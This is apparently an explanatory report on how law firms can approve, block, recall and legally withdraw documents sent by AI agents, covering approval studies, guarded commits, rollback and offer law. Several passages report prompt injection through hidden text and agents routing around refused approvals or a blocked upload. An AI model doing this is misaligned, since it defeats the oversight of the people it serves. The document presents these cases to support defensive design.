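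### Users who approve almost everything

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve actions as the agent worked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of such requests, up from 93% in its earlier article.

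A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99. To measure how often reviewers catch dangerous requests, someone has to plant requests that they should refuse.

Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in a study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

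An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%) and let 116 through. The testers stopped six of those 116, so adding them as a second check would have raised the detection rate only to 89.6%.

Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most approval requests with its classifier, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose than a solicitor, because the code wasn't theirs. The danger was visible in the command itself, whereas neither a person nor a classifier could tell from the plumber's letter that the customer had already paid £500 in cash. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

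Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which give them more to judge, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A complete letter is more like a plan than a command, so the 13.6% figure is probably too low for a solicitor who reads one. But a firm could easily recreate the conditions behind that figure by asking her to approve every customer lookup, file conversion and attachment. It would do better to let the agent prepare the letter without interruption and ask her for one decision before sending it.

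*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't explain what the action would do. "Send letter_v3.pdf?" has the same fault, because a person can answer it without learning anything about the letter. These are all reports of failures, so they can't show how often approval works.

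### Does a better screen help?

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the approval screen affects people's decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 actions proposed by an agent, six of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in all. The tasks involved email, calendars, cloud documents and purchasing, and none was specifically legal.

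In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into the report, and the agent then asks permission to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can tell the request is unsafe only if she knows what the user prohibited and what the agent put in the file.

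| Display | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The details that the software will use, such as the file and recipient | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | The exact action, the user's original instructions and every earlier step in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
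| Consequence display | The same facts as the full log, arranged around what the action would do | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers approved 37 fewer unsafe requests with the fullest display than with the conventional prompt. Adding information accounted for 27 of these, and rearranging it accounted for the other ten. After statistical adjustment, the new layout reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the experiment didn't establish that the layout itself helps. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with both the new layout and the log.

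Volunteers who saw the fullest display also refused more legitimate requests. At the same rates, if ten of 1,000 letters were wrong, the fullest display would stop about three more wrong letters than the conventional prompt and hold up about 58 more good ones. The rates would probably change in practice, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and they recommend testing that next.

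They also tested software that blocks an action when its record of earlier steps shows a violation or is incomplete. In 120 runs with malicious content, the software reduced completed unsafe actions from 52 to six with one small model and from 58 to seven with another. The number of ordinary tasks completed fell by four with each model. The attacks were scripted, and the software had access to every step, which may not be true in an office. Still, the result supports having software block the violations it can identify and asking people about those it can't.

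### What a legal review screen should show

Nobody seems to have tested a review screen with lawyers who approve an agent's letters. The best available approach is to combine the evidence on court files and on agents' requests with the known ways these letters go wrong. The table applies this approach to the plumber's letter before action, which demands £2,000 plus £25.86 in interest.

| Part of the screen | What the reviewer sees | What it could reveal |
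|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The exact address and attachments that the software will use, next to the customer's record | The letter is going to the wrong J. Patel |
| Changes from the template | The altered words highlighted, such as a reply period cut from 30 days to 14 | An edit that nobody asked for |
| Source for each fact | The due date next to the line of the invoice that it came from | The agent has read 3 April as 4 March |
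| Unresolved checks | "Payments after 20 May not confirmed" and "one unpaid invoice not included" | A cash payment or a forgotten debt |
| Legal effect of sending | "Demands £2,025.86, threatens a court claim after 30 days and makes no settlement offer" | A threat or offer that the plumber hasn't authorised |

The agent should cite passages that the reviewer can check rather than explain why it is confident. Earlier research cited by Worledge and colleagues found that free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong advice, while evidence they can verify reduces that reliance. In the court experiment, the assistant could show only quotations that matched text in the file. The largest improvements came on requirements where students would otherwise have searched through many pages.

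The list of unresolved checks needs to be short, because a reviewer who sees twenty warnings on every document will soon ignore them. Liu and colleagues, for example, built citation checkers that find most planted errors but raise many false alarms. Checks that passed can go in a separate panel, but a check that couldn't run belongs on the main screen, because otherwise the reviewer may assume it passed.

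A plain statement of the legal effect saves the reviewer from working it out, but she may then trust the statement instead of the letter. Hossain and colleagues raise this concern about their own display, which they didn't test with wrong summaries. The software should therefore take the amount, deadline and recipient from the final document and the sending instructions, and link each to where it appears.

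Roitman recommends letting the reviewer approve, reject or modify, and stating clearly what happens if nobody answers. The agent should wait for an answer. If an hour's silence counts as approval, the approval screen becomes a hold window, and there might be nobody watching it. If a limitation period is about to end and nobody has answered, the software should alert another reviewer.

### How an approval can cover the wrong letter

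Suppose a solicitor reads and approves the plumber's letter at ten o'clock. Five minutes later, the agent tidies the wording and changes the reply period to 14 days. The log correctly records that she approved a letter to J. Patel that morning, but he receives a version she never saw.

Email approval is particularly prone to confusion about which version was approved. In the Mixus presentation published by Stanford CodeX, an associate on an email chain replies that he has looked at everything and it looks good. Mixus treats that kind of reply as a record of who checked the work. If the chain contains three versions of a contract, the reply may not show which one he read.

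An agent can also apply an approval to a document that nobody has reviewed. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had missed and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In some cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. A legal agent could make the same mistake by treating approval of one customer's letter as permission to send the next. Wang and colleagues warn that buttons such as "always allow" widen an agent's permissions over time, with no systematic way to narrow them again.

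Finally, the agent may find a route that doesn't require approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews with software practitioners about permissions. One practitioner had refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it respected the limit. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but a classifier stopped it. A law firm's agent that can't get a letter through the approval screen might likewise try to send it from an ordinary mailbox, if it has access to one.

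### Guarded commits

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that addresses all three problems. The agent prepares the document but can't send it. A separate component checks the approval in a ledger, where software can add entries but nobody can change existing ones, and sends the document only if four conditions hold.

The approval must cover the route the letter took. Suppose the firm lets the plumber approve letters about undisputed debts but requires a solicitor if the customer has objected. J. Patel answers the reminder by saying that the boiler still leaks, so the letter takes the disputed route. The plumber's approval then doesn't count, even if he has already approved the same words. The design allows one decision-maker at each gate, so a claim that needs the plumber to confirm the facts and a solicitor to check the law would need two gates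 or an extension of the design.

The approval must also be based on the version of the firm's rules and the state of the ledger that the software fixed when it started the job. If the firm decides in June that a solicitor must read every letter for more than £1,500, the plumber's approval under May's rules can't authorise a job that starts in June. But a job that started in May could apparently still finish under the old rules, so the firm should cancel unfinished jobs when it changes its rules.

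The document sent must be the one the reviewer approved. The software checks this with a hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing "30 days" to "14 days" after approval changes the hash, so the sending component blocks the letter. If the solicitor corrects the interest from £39.01 to £25.86 during her review, the ledger stores hashes of the original letter, her edit and the corrected letter. The software confirms that the edit turns the original into the corrected version, and may then send only that version.

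A firm should hash the letter, attachments, recipient and delivery method together. If the hash covers only the letter, the agent could send it to the wrong person and the hash would still match. The reviewer should see the final PDF, because converting a Word file after approval would change the hash. An unchanged letter can also become false after approval. If a customer pays on Tuesday, a payment demand approved on Monday will still match its hash on Wednesday, so the software should check the accounts again just before sending it.

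The last condition covers reused and automated approvals. The software may reuse a decision only if the rules and relevant facts match and the original reviewer still has the necessary authority. It must also create a new entry linked to the original decision. One approval wouldn't cover two letters from the same template, because their customers and sums differ. A firm may instead write a rule that lets certain letters skip human review, but the firm must specify which letters qualify and which checks they must pass.

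All this depends on a separate sending credential, such as the mailbox password or court portal login, that only the sending component holds. If the agent has a copy, it can email the letter directly and bypass the four conditions. The firm can also block the agent's access to mail servers and court portals, or have the software issue a temporary credential for one approved letter.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design through a reconstruction from 271,035 public records of past work: 236,532 translations, 33,056 code changes and 1,447 writing suggestions. They didn't test it in a deployed legal system. The software reproduced the stored hash whenever a document was available. It also correctly accepted or rejected all 999 artificial workflows built to test whether it would notice a missing or unsuitable approval. Neither result shows that the design would stop an agent from bypassing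 the gate in a real office, and the public records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority.

In the reconstruction, one rule let short translations from supposedly low-risk subjects skip review if they passed automated checks. In about 63% of the reviews it would have skipped, the rule's decision differed from the human's. Many of the human changes may have been stylistic, so this isn't an error rate. But a law firm might also describe its payment reminders as short and low-risk, and it should compare any such rule with past human decisions before relying on it.

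A guarded commit will also send a bad letter if a person has approved it. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of harmful errors, but one letter in ten goes out by a route that bypasses her. If those letters are as error-prone as the rest, the firm catches only 72% of harmful errors. Closing that route would raise the rate to 80%. Any further improvement would have to come from the reviewer, her screen or the checks that run before she sees the letter.

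## What can software stop or recall after the agent has sent a document?

Once a letter has reached the customer, software can restore the firm's own records, but it can't change the fact that he has read it. Suppose the plumber's letter before action goes out on Monday, and on Tuesday the plumber remembers that J. Patel paid in full the week before. In a few seconds, the firm can correct the accounts, delete the reply deadline and mark the letter as withdrawn. But Patel still has a threat of court action in his inbox, and he may already have forwarded it to a solicitor or paid a second time.

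### The saga pattern

The saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987, is a standard way for software to undo a job with several steps. Each step has a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the steps already completed, starting with the most recent. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to groups of AI agents. In its example, an agent books a trip, the flight booking fails, and the system cancels the hotel and the train.

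The plumber's letter has four steps.

| Step | Compensating action | Does it restore the earlier state? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft the letter | Mark the draft as withdrawn | Yes |
| 2. Log it on the case file | Add an entry that records the withdrawal | Nearly: the old entry stays, as it should |
| 3. Email it to the customer | Try to recall it, then send a correction | No |
| 4. Enter the reply deadline in the calendar | Remove the deadline | Yes |

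When the plumber reports the payment, the software works through the table from bottom to top. It removes the deadline first, because the agent might otherwise file a claim when the deadline passes. It records the withdrawal only after the correction has gone out, since other software may treat a withdrawn letter as a solved problem.

The trip-booking system runs its compensating actions without human approval. Here, a person should read every correction before it goes out, because it is another letter to the same customer, written by the agent minutes after it got the first one wrong.

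The order of the steps also matters. If the calendar is down when the agent reaches step 4, a saga followed literally would withdraw a letter that has nothing wrong with it. It makes more sense to retry the calendar, or to enter the deadline before sending the email, so that a failure in the firm's own systems doesn't affect the customer. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) similarly suggests moving irreversible steps to the end of a job.

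They also propose a rule for how far back to go. The software finds the earliest action with outside effects that conflicts with the corrected instructions, keeps everything before it and compensates for the rest. Suppose the payment reminder correctly asked for £2,000, but the letter before action added too much interest and the claim repeated the mistake. The reminder can stand, but the firm has to deal with the letter and the claim. In 1,008 test runs, this rule produced work about as good as a complete restart and wasted less than a tenth as many finished steps. The tests used simulated tools, so no real customer had to accept a correction.

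### Which actions can a firm really undo?

Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi (2026) count it as irreversible in *Can You Undo It?*. They sort agents' actions into five levels, called Reversibility Classes, and suggest how much freedom an agent should have at each. The legal examples in the table are illustrations.

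| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading an invoice | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Changing an internal deadline after saving the old one | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a meeting room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use an approved budget |
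| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can open a client's file | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Emailing a letter to the customer | Never act alone |

Exact restoration is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or whoever it acts for can put that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. The calendar entry can meet all three conditions, but the emailed letter fails the last one on delivery. The scheme therefore classes intended delivery to an outsider as R4, even if the sender can later delete the message, and a firm can't override that label by keeping a backup.

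The disagreement about email partly depends on what went wrong. A prompt correction may fix a wrong reply date if the customer hasn't yet relied on it, but a second email won't help if the agent has sent the plumber's lowest acceptable offer to the other side. Software has to classify the action before anyone knows which kind of mistake it contains, so R4 is the safer label for deciding what the agent may do.

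A firm can give standing permission for its reminders, as long as it doesn't count on getting them back. The suggested policy for R4 would have a person read every reminder, but Waghmare and Sufi themselves say that reversibility doesn't replace an assessment of severity, and on the earlier figures most reminders aren't worth checking.

The scheme comes with a registry of 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. It lists 333 tools as R0, 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4, the irreversible class. R4 holds more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI suggestions, his ratings matched the registry for only 75 of 148 tools and were higher for 67. Some of the differences came from assumptions about outside observers. Under the current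 rules, for instance, an automatic notification doesn't affect the class of the change that triggers it. A calendar entry could count as restorable even if the calendar emails an invitation to the other side's solicitor, so a law firm should check what its tools send as a side effect.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, to see when their software would have requested approval. Once the agent has read any data, the software requires approval for every call that could carry information out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs, and the software would have requested approval before that action in all 29. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have done so in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have made 1,904 requests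 for approval, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule.

All 11 additional cases involved fetching web pages, which looks like reading but can reveal information to the site's owner. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the result fell back to 18. The analysis couldn't include another 18 successful attacks because nobody could link them to a single action. The replay also can't show that a person would have refused the requests, and people often fail to refuse them. For a law firm, the most useful lesson is that client information can leave through a tool that nobody thinks of as a way to send documents.

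Restoring the firm's own records can erase work that other people did after the agent's mistake. In the same researchers' file tests, putting back the whole saved copy erased a colleague's later edit every time. A merge removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. A firm that restores Monday's calendar to remove one wrong deadline will likewise lose a hearing date that somebody entered on Tuesday. The firm should remove only that deadline, and only if nobody has changed it since.

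### Looking for a way back before acting

SagaLLM prepares compensating actions in advance but runs them only after something has failed. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a way to reverse an action before running it, and blocks the action if there isn't one. A person writes down what reverses each tool's effects, and the software gives each action a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a partial one such as a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an effect on the outside world scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software refuses anything below 0.80.

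With this rule, the agent would never send anything, because every email has an outside effect. POLAR has another mode that asks the user for approval, but Kang and colleagues report no verified comparison of its performance. The mode also accepts an affirmative word in the user's recent messages as consent, so a plumber who has just typed "yes" to a question about his address might approve a letter by accident.

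The blocking mode had mixed results in simulated customer service. Across six models and three industries, it raised the average task score in eight of 18 combinations. Most of the gains were for weaker models handling airline bookings, while stronger models often did worse with it. A simplified version of SagaLLM's approach raised the score in seven combinations. The scores measure completed tasks, so a system that prevents a serious mistake by refusing to act may not score higher for it.

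Few researchers test recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions based on that stored information, and none reported how often recovery worked or what resources it took after the information was corrupted. The survey doesn't cover the whole field, but it searched specifically for work on rollback, so the low number is stronger evidence that such work is rare. This gap matters because the agent's memory may still contain a mistake after the firm has dealt with the letter. If the firm corrects the due date in its accounts but not in the agent's notes, the agent may use the wrong date again in the claim.

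### Holding a letter before it leaves

A hold window is more dependable than recall because the message hasn't reached the recipient yet. According to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, a Gmail user can cancel a message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds after clicking Send. Microsoft says a rule in classic Outlook can hold all outgoing mail for up to 120 minutes. The new Outlook allows only 10 seconds. An answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025) said the new version couldn't delay all messages automatically, although users could schedule them one at a time.

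Classic Outlook holds delayed messages in the Outbox on the user's computer. Kansas City Kansas Community College's *Delay sending e-mails in Outook* warns that a scheduled message leaves only if the computer is on and Outlook is open. A letter approved at five o'clock may therefore sit on a closed laptop until morning and miss a midnight deadline.

These settings also belong to the email program that a person uses, and an agent that passes its letters straight to the mail server may bypass them. A firm should therefore build the hold into the component that sends the documents. The firm can then choose a different hold for each type of document and make sure that urgent ones reach a person.

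A hold helps only if a reviewer reads the letter in time or the software receives new information. For example, if a letter before action is held overnight, the software can check the next morning's bank records and stop the letter if the customer has just paid. Suppose 2% of letters contain a harmful error and the overnight checks catch one in ten of them. At the earlier figure of £475 per error sent, the hold saves an average of 95p per letter. Waiting another day for £2,000 costs the plumber about 44p at 8% a year, so the hold is worthwhile, though not by much. A ten-second hold would be free, but it would catch almost no errors because no new information arrives that quickly.

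### Recalling an email

Recall works best inside one organisation. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* says the service deletes the message from colleagues' mailboxes and keeps trying for up to 24 hours. By default, it deletes the message even if they have read it. Senders can recall messages up to 365 days old by default, but Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) says administrators can set the limit from five minutes to ten years.

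Recall doesn't delete copies that the recipient has forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule, or that the system has automatically forwarded outside the organisation. If the recipient's mailbox is on a litigation hold, which preserves messages for a court case, the recalled message still turns up in searches for evidence. Recipients aren't told about the deletion unless an administrator has switched on notices, so a colleague may find that an email they have already read has disappeared without explanation.

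Microsoft's message-tracking tool gives a recall request the status "Failed" even when the recall has succeeded, because the system discards the request at the end whether or not the recall worked. The actual result is in a separate detail field, so an agent that reads only the status would report every successful recall as a failure.

A sending agent's documents, though, go to people outside the firm. Until recently, Microsoft's recall worked only within the sender's organisation. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that one organisation would be able to recall messages sent to another, starting in mid-August. Microsoft's roadmap entry (2026) later changed from "in development" to "rolling out". The feature is off by default. The recipient organisation's administrator has to switch it on and list each organisation that may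 recall messages, and the recall fails if the sender's organisation isn't on the list.

A law firm and a regular corporate client might agree to list each other, but an opponent's solicitors have no reason to let the other side delete messages from their mailboxes. The plumber's customers are even less likely to be covered, because many of them use personal email. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) confirms that a message sent to a Gmail or Proton address can't be recalled. A firm that sends from Gmail can't recall a message either once the cancellation period is over, according to University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

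### Links, signatures and court filings

A firm has more control if it emails a link to a document on its own system instead of attaching the file. It can withdraw access at any time, and the system's records may show whether anyone opened the document first. If nobody did, withdrawing the link is almost as good as never having sent it. But a recipient who has already downloaded the document or taken a screenshot keeps that copy. Links work well for sending a contract draft to a regular client, but a customer may reasonably ignore a link in an unexpected email about a debt.

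E-signature services give the sender longer to stop a document. DocuSign calls a set of documents sent for signature an "envelope", and the sender can void it while it is in progress. DocuSign's *Quick Tip* explains that voiding invalidates any signatures already collected and stops the remaining recipients from viewing or signing the documents. Anyone who has finished signing keeps access to the documents, which are marked with a "void" watermark. Once everybody has signed, the sender can no longer void the envelope, according to University of Rochester Medical Center's *DocuSign Voiding Envelopes* (2022). Voiding cannot be undone, so a firm that voids the wrong envelope has to create a new one.

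The signing order can therefore work as a hold window. If the firm's own signatory signs last, the envelope can't complete without her, and she can void it even after the other side has signed. If she signs first, the envelope completes as soon as the other side signs, which may be outside working hours. Whether a voided or completed contract binds anyone is a question for a lawyer. The sender has to give a reason for voiding, and the software emails it to the people who have already signed. An agent shouldn't write that reason on its own, because a reason like "we offered too much" would reveal what the firm wanted to take back.

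Documents filed through court portals are the hardest to stop or recall. The US federal courts' filing system generally puts a document on the docket, the court's list of filings in a case, as soon as a lawyer submits it, and notifies the other parties. The lawyer can't delete it and has to ask the clerk's office or the judge to correct the record. Other portals hold a filing until court staff accept it, so a quick phone call may still stop it. Before a firm connects an agent to a portal, it should find out whether a filer can cancel a submission, whether a rejected filing keeps its original date, and whom to call outside office hours.

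### What to do when a wrong letter has gone out

Suppose the agent is sending 100 payment reminders in one batch. Sixty have gone out and 40 are waiting when a customer rings to say that his invoice wasn't due in March. The firm should respond in this order:

1. **Stop the agent.** Withdraw the credential that lets it send, because an instruction in the chat window depends on the model obeying it. Pause it without closing its browser or restarting it.
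2. **Freeze the queue.** Stop everything that could still leave without the agent, including held and scheduled emails, automatic retries and signature reminders. Give a person any deadlines that expire in the next few days.
3. **Find every affected document.** Search for the shared fault, whether or not anybody has complained.
4. **Try technical recall.** Start with whatever is about to become impossible, such as voiding an envelope that needs one more signature.
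5. **Hand over to a lawyer.** Give her the list of documents and recipients, what was wrong with each, the result of each recall attempt and any deadlines still running.

Pausing is better than closing the browser, which may contain the only copy of what the agent was typing. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in plain boxes but Safari didn't, and all three lost text in rich editors with formatting buttons. A half-completed claim form could be lost in the same way.

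The firm can also restrict the agent instead of switching it off. Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that a firm needs more options than allowing or denying an action, such as pausing, deferring and narrowing what the agent may do. In this incident, the firm could remove the agent's access to email but let it keep reading files. That might help with the search if ordinary code or a person confirms the results, since the agent has already misread these invoices once.

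The customer who rang is probably one of many. As calculated earlier, about 36% of dates are valid in both British and American order. If the agent misread all of them, around 22 of the 60 reminders are wrong. Some of those customers will pay the extra interest without comment, so a firm that writes only to people who complain will miss them. The search should also cover documents that reused the wrong date, such as a letter before action from last week.

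If the agent has sent confidential material to an opponent, someone should call the lawyer before step 5, while the others are still freezing the queue, because a clumsy recall notice may draw attention to the document. Nobody should send an apology or delete the firm's copies before she has decided what to do.

### The log behind the procedure

Steps 3 to 5 depend on records that the firm must create before anything goes wrong. For each step, SagaLLM's log stores the inputs, outputs, time, completion status, dependent steps and compensating action. A firm that sends legal documents needs to record somewhat more.

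| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The exact file sent, with its hash | Proving what the recipient has |
| Recipient, channel and the provider's message or receipt number | Recalling the message or asking the court about it |
| Versions of the model, prompt, template and rules | Finding other documents with the same fault |
| The source of each fact | Finding every letter that relied on a wrong entry |
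| Later documents that reused those facts | Correcting the claim as well as the letter |
| The time of each attempt to send, and of any confirmation | Spotting documents that may or may not have gone |
| The compensating action, who may take it and when it expires | Deciding what to do first |
| Each recall attempt and its result for each recipient | Telling the lawyer who still has the document |

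The log should link each document to its approval record and be stored where the agent can't change it. Tallam recommends a tamper-evident log, in which any later alteration would show. The firm can't rely on its email provider for the whole log. For instance, Microsoft says that recalls don't appear in its mailbox audit logs, so the firm has to save the recall reports itself.

SagaLLM also records the model's reasons for each decision. These can suggest where to look for a mistake, but the model generates them too, and they may not describe what caused it. The source of the due date is better evidence than the agent's explanation.

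### How a retry can send the same document twice

The saga pattern assumes that each step either happens completely or not at all. A lost confirmation from the court's portal breaks that assumption. Retrying may file the claim twice, as in the earlier example. Running the compensating actions is no safer, because the software may tell the plumber there is no claim when the court has already issued one.

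The usual protection against filing twice is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every attempt. If the portal supports these keys, it treats the second submission as a repeat and returns the original receipt. If it doesn't, the firm's software has to check for repeats. It records that it is about to file before it contacts the portal, and records the receipt afterwards. If the first record exists but the receipt doesn't, the claim may have gone through, so the software should look for it on the portal before trying again, and ask a person if it can't tell.

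Restoring the agent from a backup can cause the same problem. Suppose the firm restores the agent to its 9:00 state because of an error, but the agent emailed Patel at 9:05. The restored agent has no record of the email and sends it again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence, which keeps a record of irreversible effects so that a restored agent doesn't repeat them. A firm's sending component can do the same by checking the log before every send, but restoring the agent must not roll back the log.

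The key should combine the matter, the type of document and the stage of the case, such as "Patel, invoice 114, letter before action". The software would then stop a second letter before action on that invoice, however it was worded, until a person confirmed that the firm meant to send another. A duplicate check that compares hashes of the letters would probably miss the restored agent's letter, because a language model rarely writes the same letter twice in exactly the same words.

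## What does the law allow a sender to take back or correct?

Software usually can't retrieve a letter that has left the firm, but a second message can sometimes cancel its legal effect. If the plumber's firm emails J. Patel an offer and withdraws it before he accepts, he still has the email, but accepting the offer no longer creates a contract. How long the firm has to send the second message, and how much harm remains afterwards, depend on the kind of document the agent sent.

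### Letters that demand money or give it up

A payment reminder or letter before action doesn't create a contract or start a court case, so an English firm can withdraw one at any time by writing to the customer. Withdrawing it doesn't compensate Patel for the day he spent looking for his receipt, but if he has paid the same invoice twice, he can recover the second payment as money paid by mistake. A solicitor who discovers the error can't keep quiet and hope that he pays, because the SRA's code prohibits misleading people by omission.

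The opposite mistake is also fairly easy to undo. Suppose hidden text in Patel's reply makes the agent confirm that the £2,000 debt is settled. Under English law since *Foakes v Beer* (1884), a creditor who gives up an undisputed debt for nothing in return can usually still claim it. The plumber could lose that right if Patel had fairly relied on the message, but a customer who planted the instruction would struggle to argue that. If the two had a genuine dispute about the boiler, however, the message might form part of a binding settlement.

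### Offers that nobody has accepted

In England, someone who makes an offer can revoke it if the revocation reaches the other side before acceptance. This is true even if the person promised to keep the offer open until a set date, unless the other side gave something in return for that promise. In *Byrne v Van Tienhoven* (1880), a Cardiff firm posted an offer of tinplate to New York and posted a withdrawal a week later. The buyers accepted while the withdrawal was still on its way, and the court held the sellers to the contract.

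American law is similar, with an exception for goods. Under section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant who promises in a signed document to keep an offer open can't revoke it for the stated time, up to three months. An agent that adds "open until 30 June" to a quotation may therefore remove its user's right to withdraw it.

Formal settlement offers in English litigation are also harder to withdraw. Part 36 of the Civil Procedure Rules attaches special costs consequences to these offers and normally gives the other side at least 21 days to consider one. A notice of withdrawal served during that period takes effect only when the period ends. If the other side accepts before then, the sender has seven days to ask the court for permission to withdraw, and must show that circumstances have changed and that permission would be in the interests of justice.

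Cook (2025), in *Dr Ezebunwo Chinda v Cardiff & Vale University Health Board*, applied these rules strictly. A delayed diagnosis had left the claimant essentially paraplegic. On 2 July he offered to settle for a lump sum plus regular payments. Six days later his solicitors gave notice that he wanted to withdraw the offer, and he later explained that he preferred a single lump sum. The health board accepted the original offer on 22 July. The judge held the claimant to it because changing his mind did not count as a change of circumstances.

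Part 36 doesn't apply to small claims, so the plumber's £2,000 dispute falls under the ordinary rule. A firm with larger cases shouldn't let an agent decide to label an offer "Part 36".

### Offers with a mistake in them

Once the other side has accepted, the sender's best argument is usually mistake. *O'Grady v B15 Group Ltd* (Thornett, 2022) concerned a claim by the widow of a man killed when a lorry made an illegal U-turn. The lorry's owner had already offered to accept 60% of the blame. The widow's solicitor meant to propose that it accept 80%, but his email offered to settle on an "80/20 basis" and explained that the company would pay only 20% of her damages. The company's solicitor accepted at 10.02 the next morning, and the correction arrived ten minutes later. On a claim of about £397,500, the difference between the intended offer and the one sent was nearly £240,000.

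The widow escaped the agreement because the company's solicitor had known about the mistake. English law generally holds people to what their words appear to mean, but there is no contract if the recipient knows that the sender has misstated a term. In *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), the sellers quoted a price per pound for hare skins, which the trade priced by the piece, and the buyers couldn't hold them to that price. The company in *O'Grady* conceded that this rule would void an ordinary agreement and argued only that Part 36 excluded the rule. Thornett disagreed, at least where the mistake was obvious and the recipient recognised it when accepting.

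The speed of the correction didn't decide the case, although it must have helped to show what the solicitor had meant. If the plumber's agent offers to take £1,500 instead of £1,800, Patel has no reason to suspect a mistake, and a correction ten minutes after he accepts is too late. An offer to take £15 would give him reason to suspect one. The plumber might also argue that he never authorised an offer of £1,500. That argument will often fail if the offer came from his solicitors, because an opponent can normally assume that solicitors conducting a case have authority to settle it. The plumber would then have to claim the lost £300 from the firm.

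The mistake must also concern a term of the contract. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an employee settled a claim for shipping delays using a date for the end of unloading that was wrong by 11 days. The other side noticed and said nothing, but the settlement still stood because the date was only a reason for agreeing to the amount, not a term of the settlement. Similarly, if an AI agent misreads an invoice and bases a price on it, the offer still states the price the agent calculated, so the doctrine may not help the sender even if the customer can see the error.

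A mistaken offer may be harder to take back if it was made through an online claims portal. In *Mahoney v Royal Mail*, a low-value injury claim negotiated through a portal, the claimant asked for £5,750, the defendant offered £4,000, and the claimant then countered with £550, according to RPC's *No room for error*. The defendant accepted. The claimant's lawyers tried to withdraw the offer and sent back the money, but the Law Gazette reports that the judge refused to apply the doctrine of mistake because arguing about the error would probably cost more than the error itself. Thornett accepted that rough justice may suit a portal for small claims but not Part 36. In another portal case, *Harris v Browne*, the judge also excluded the doctrine but was willing to consider whether it was just to let a defendant accept an offer it knew was unintended. These county court decisions don't bind other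 courts, so a firm can't be sure that it can reverse an obvious typing error in a portal.

### When software makes the contract

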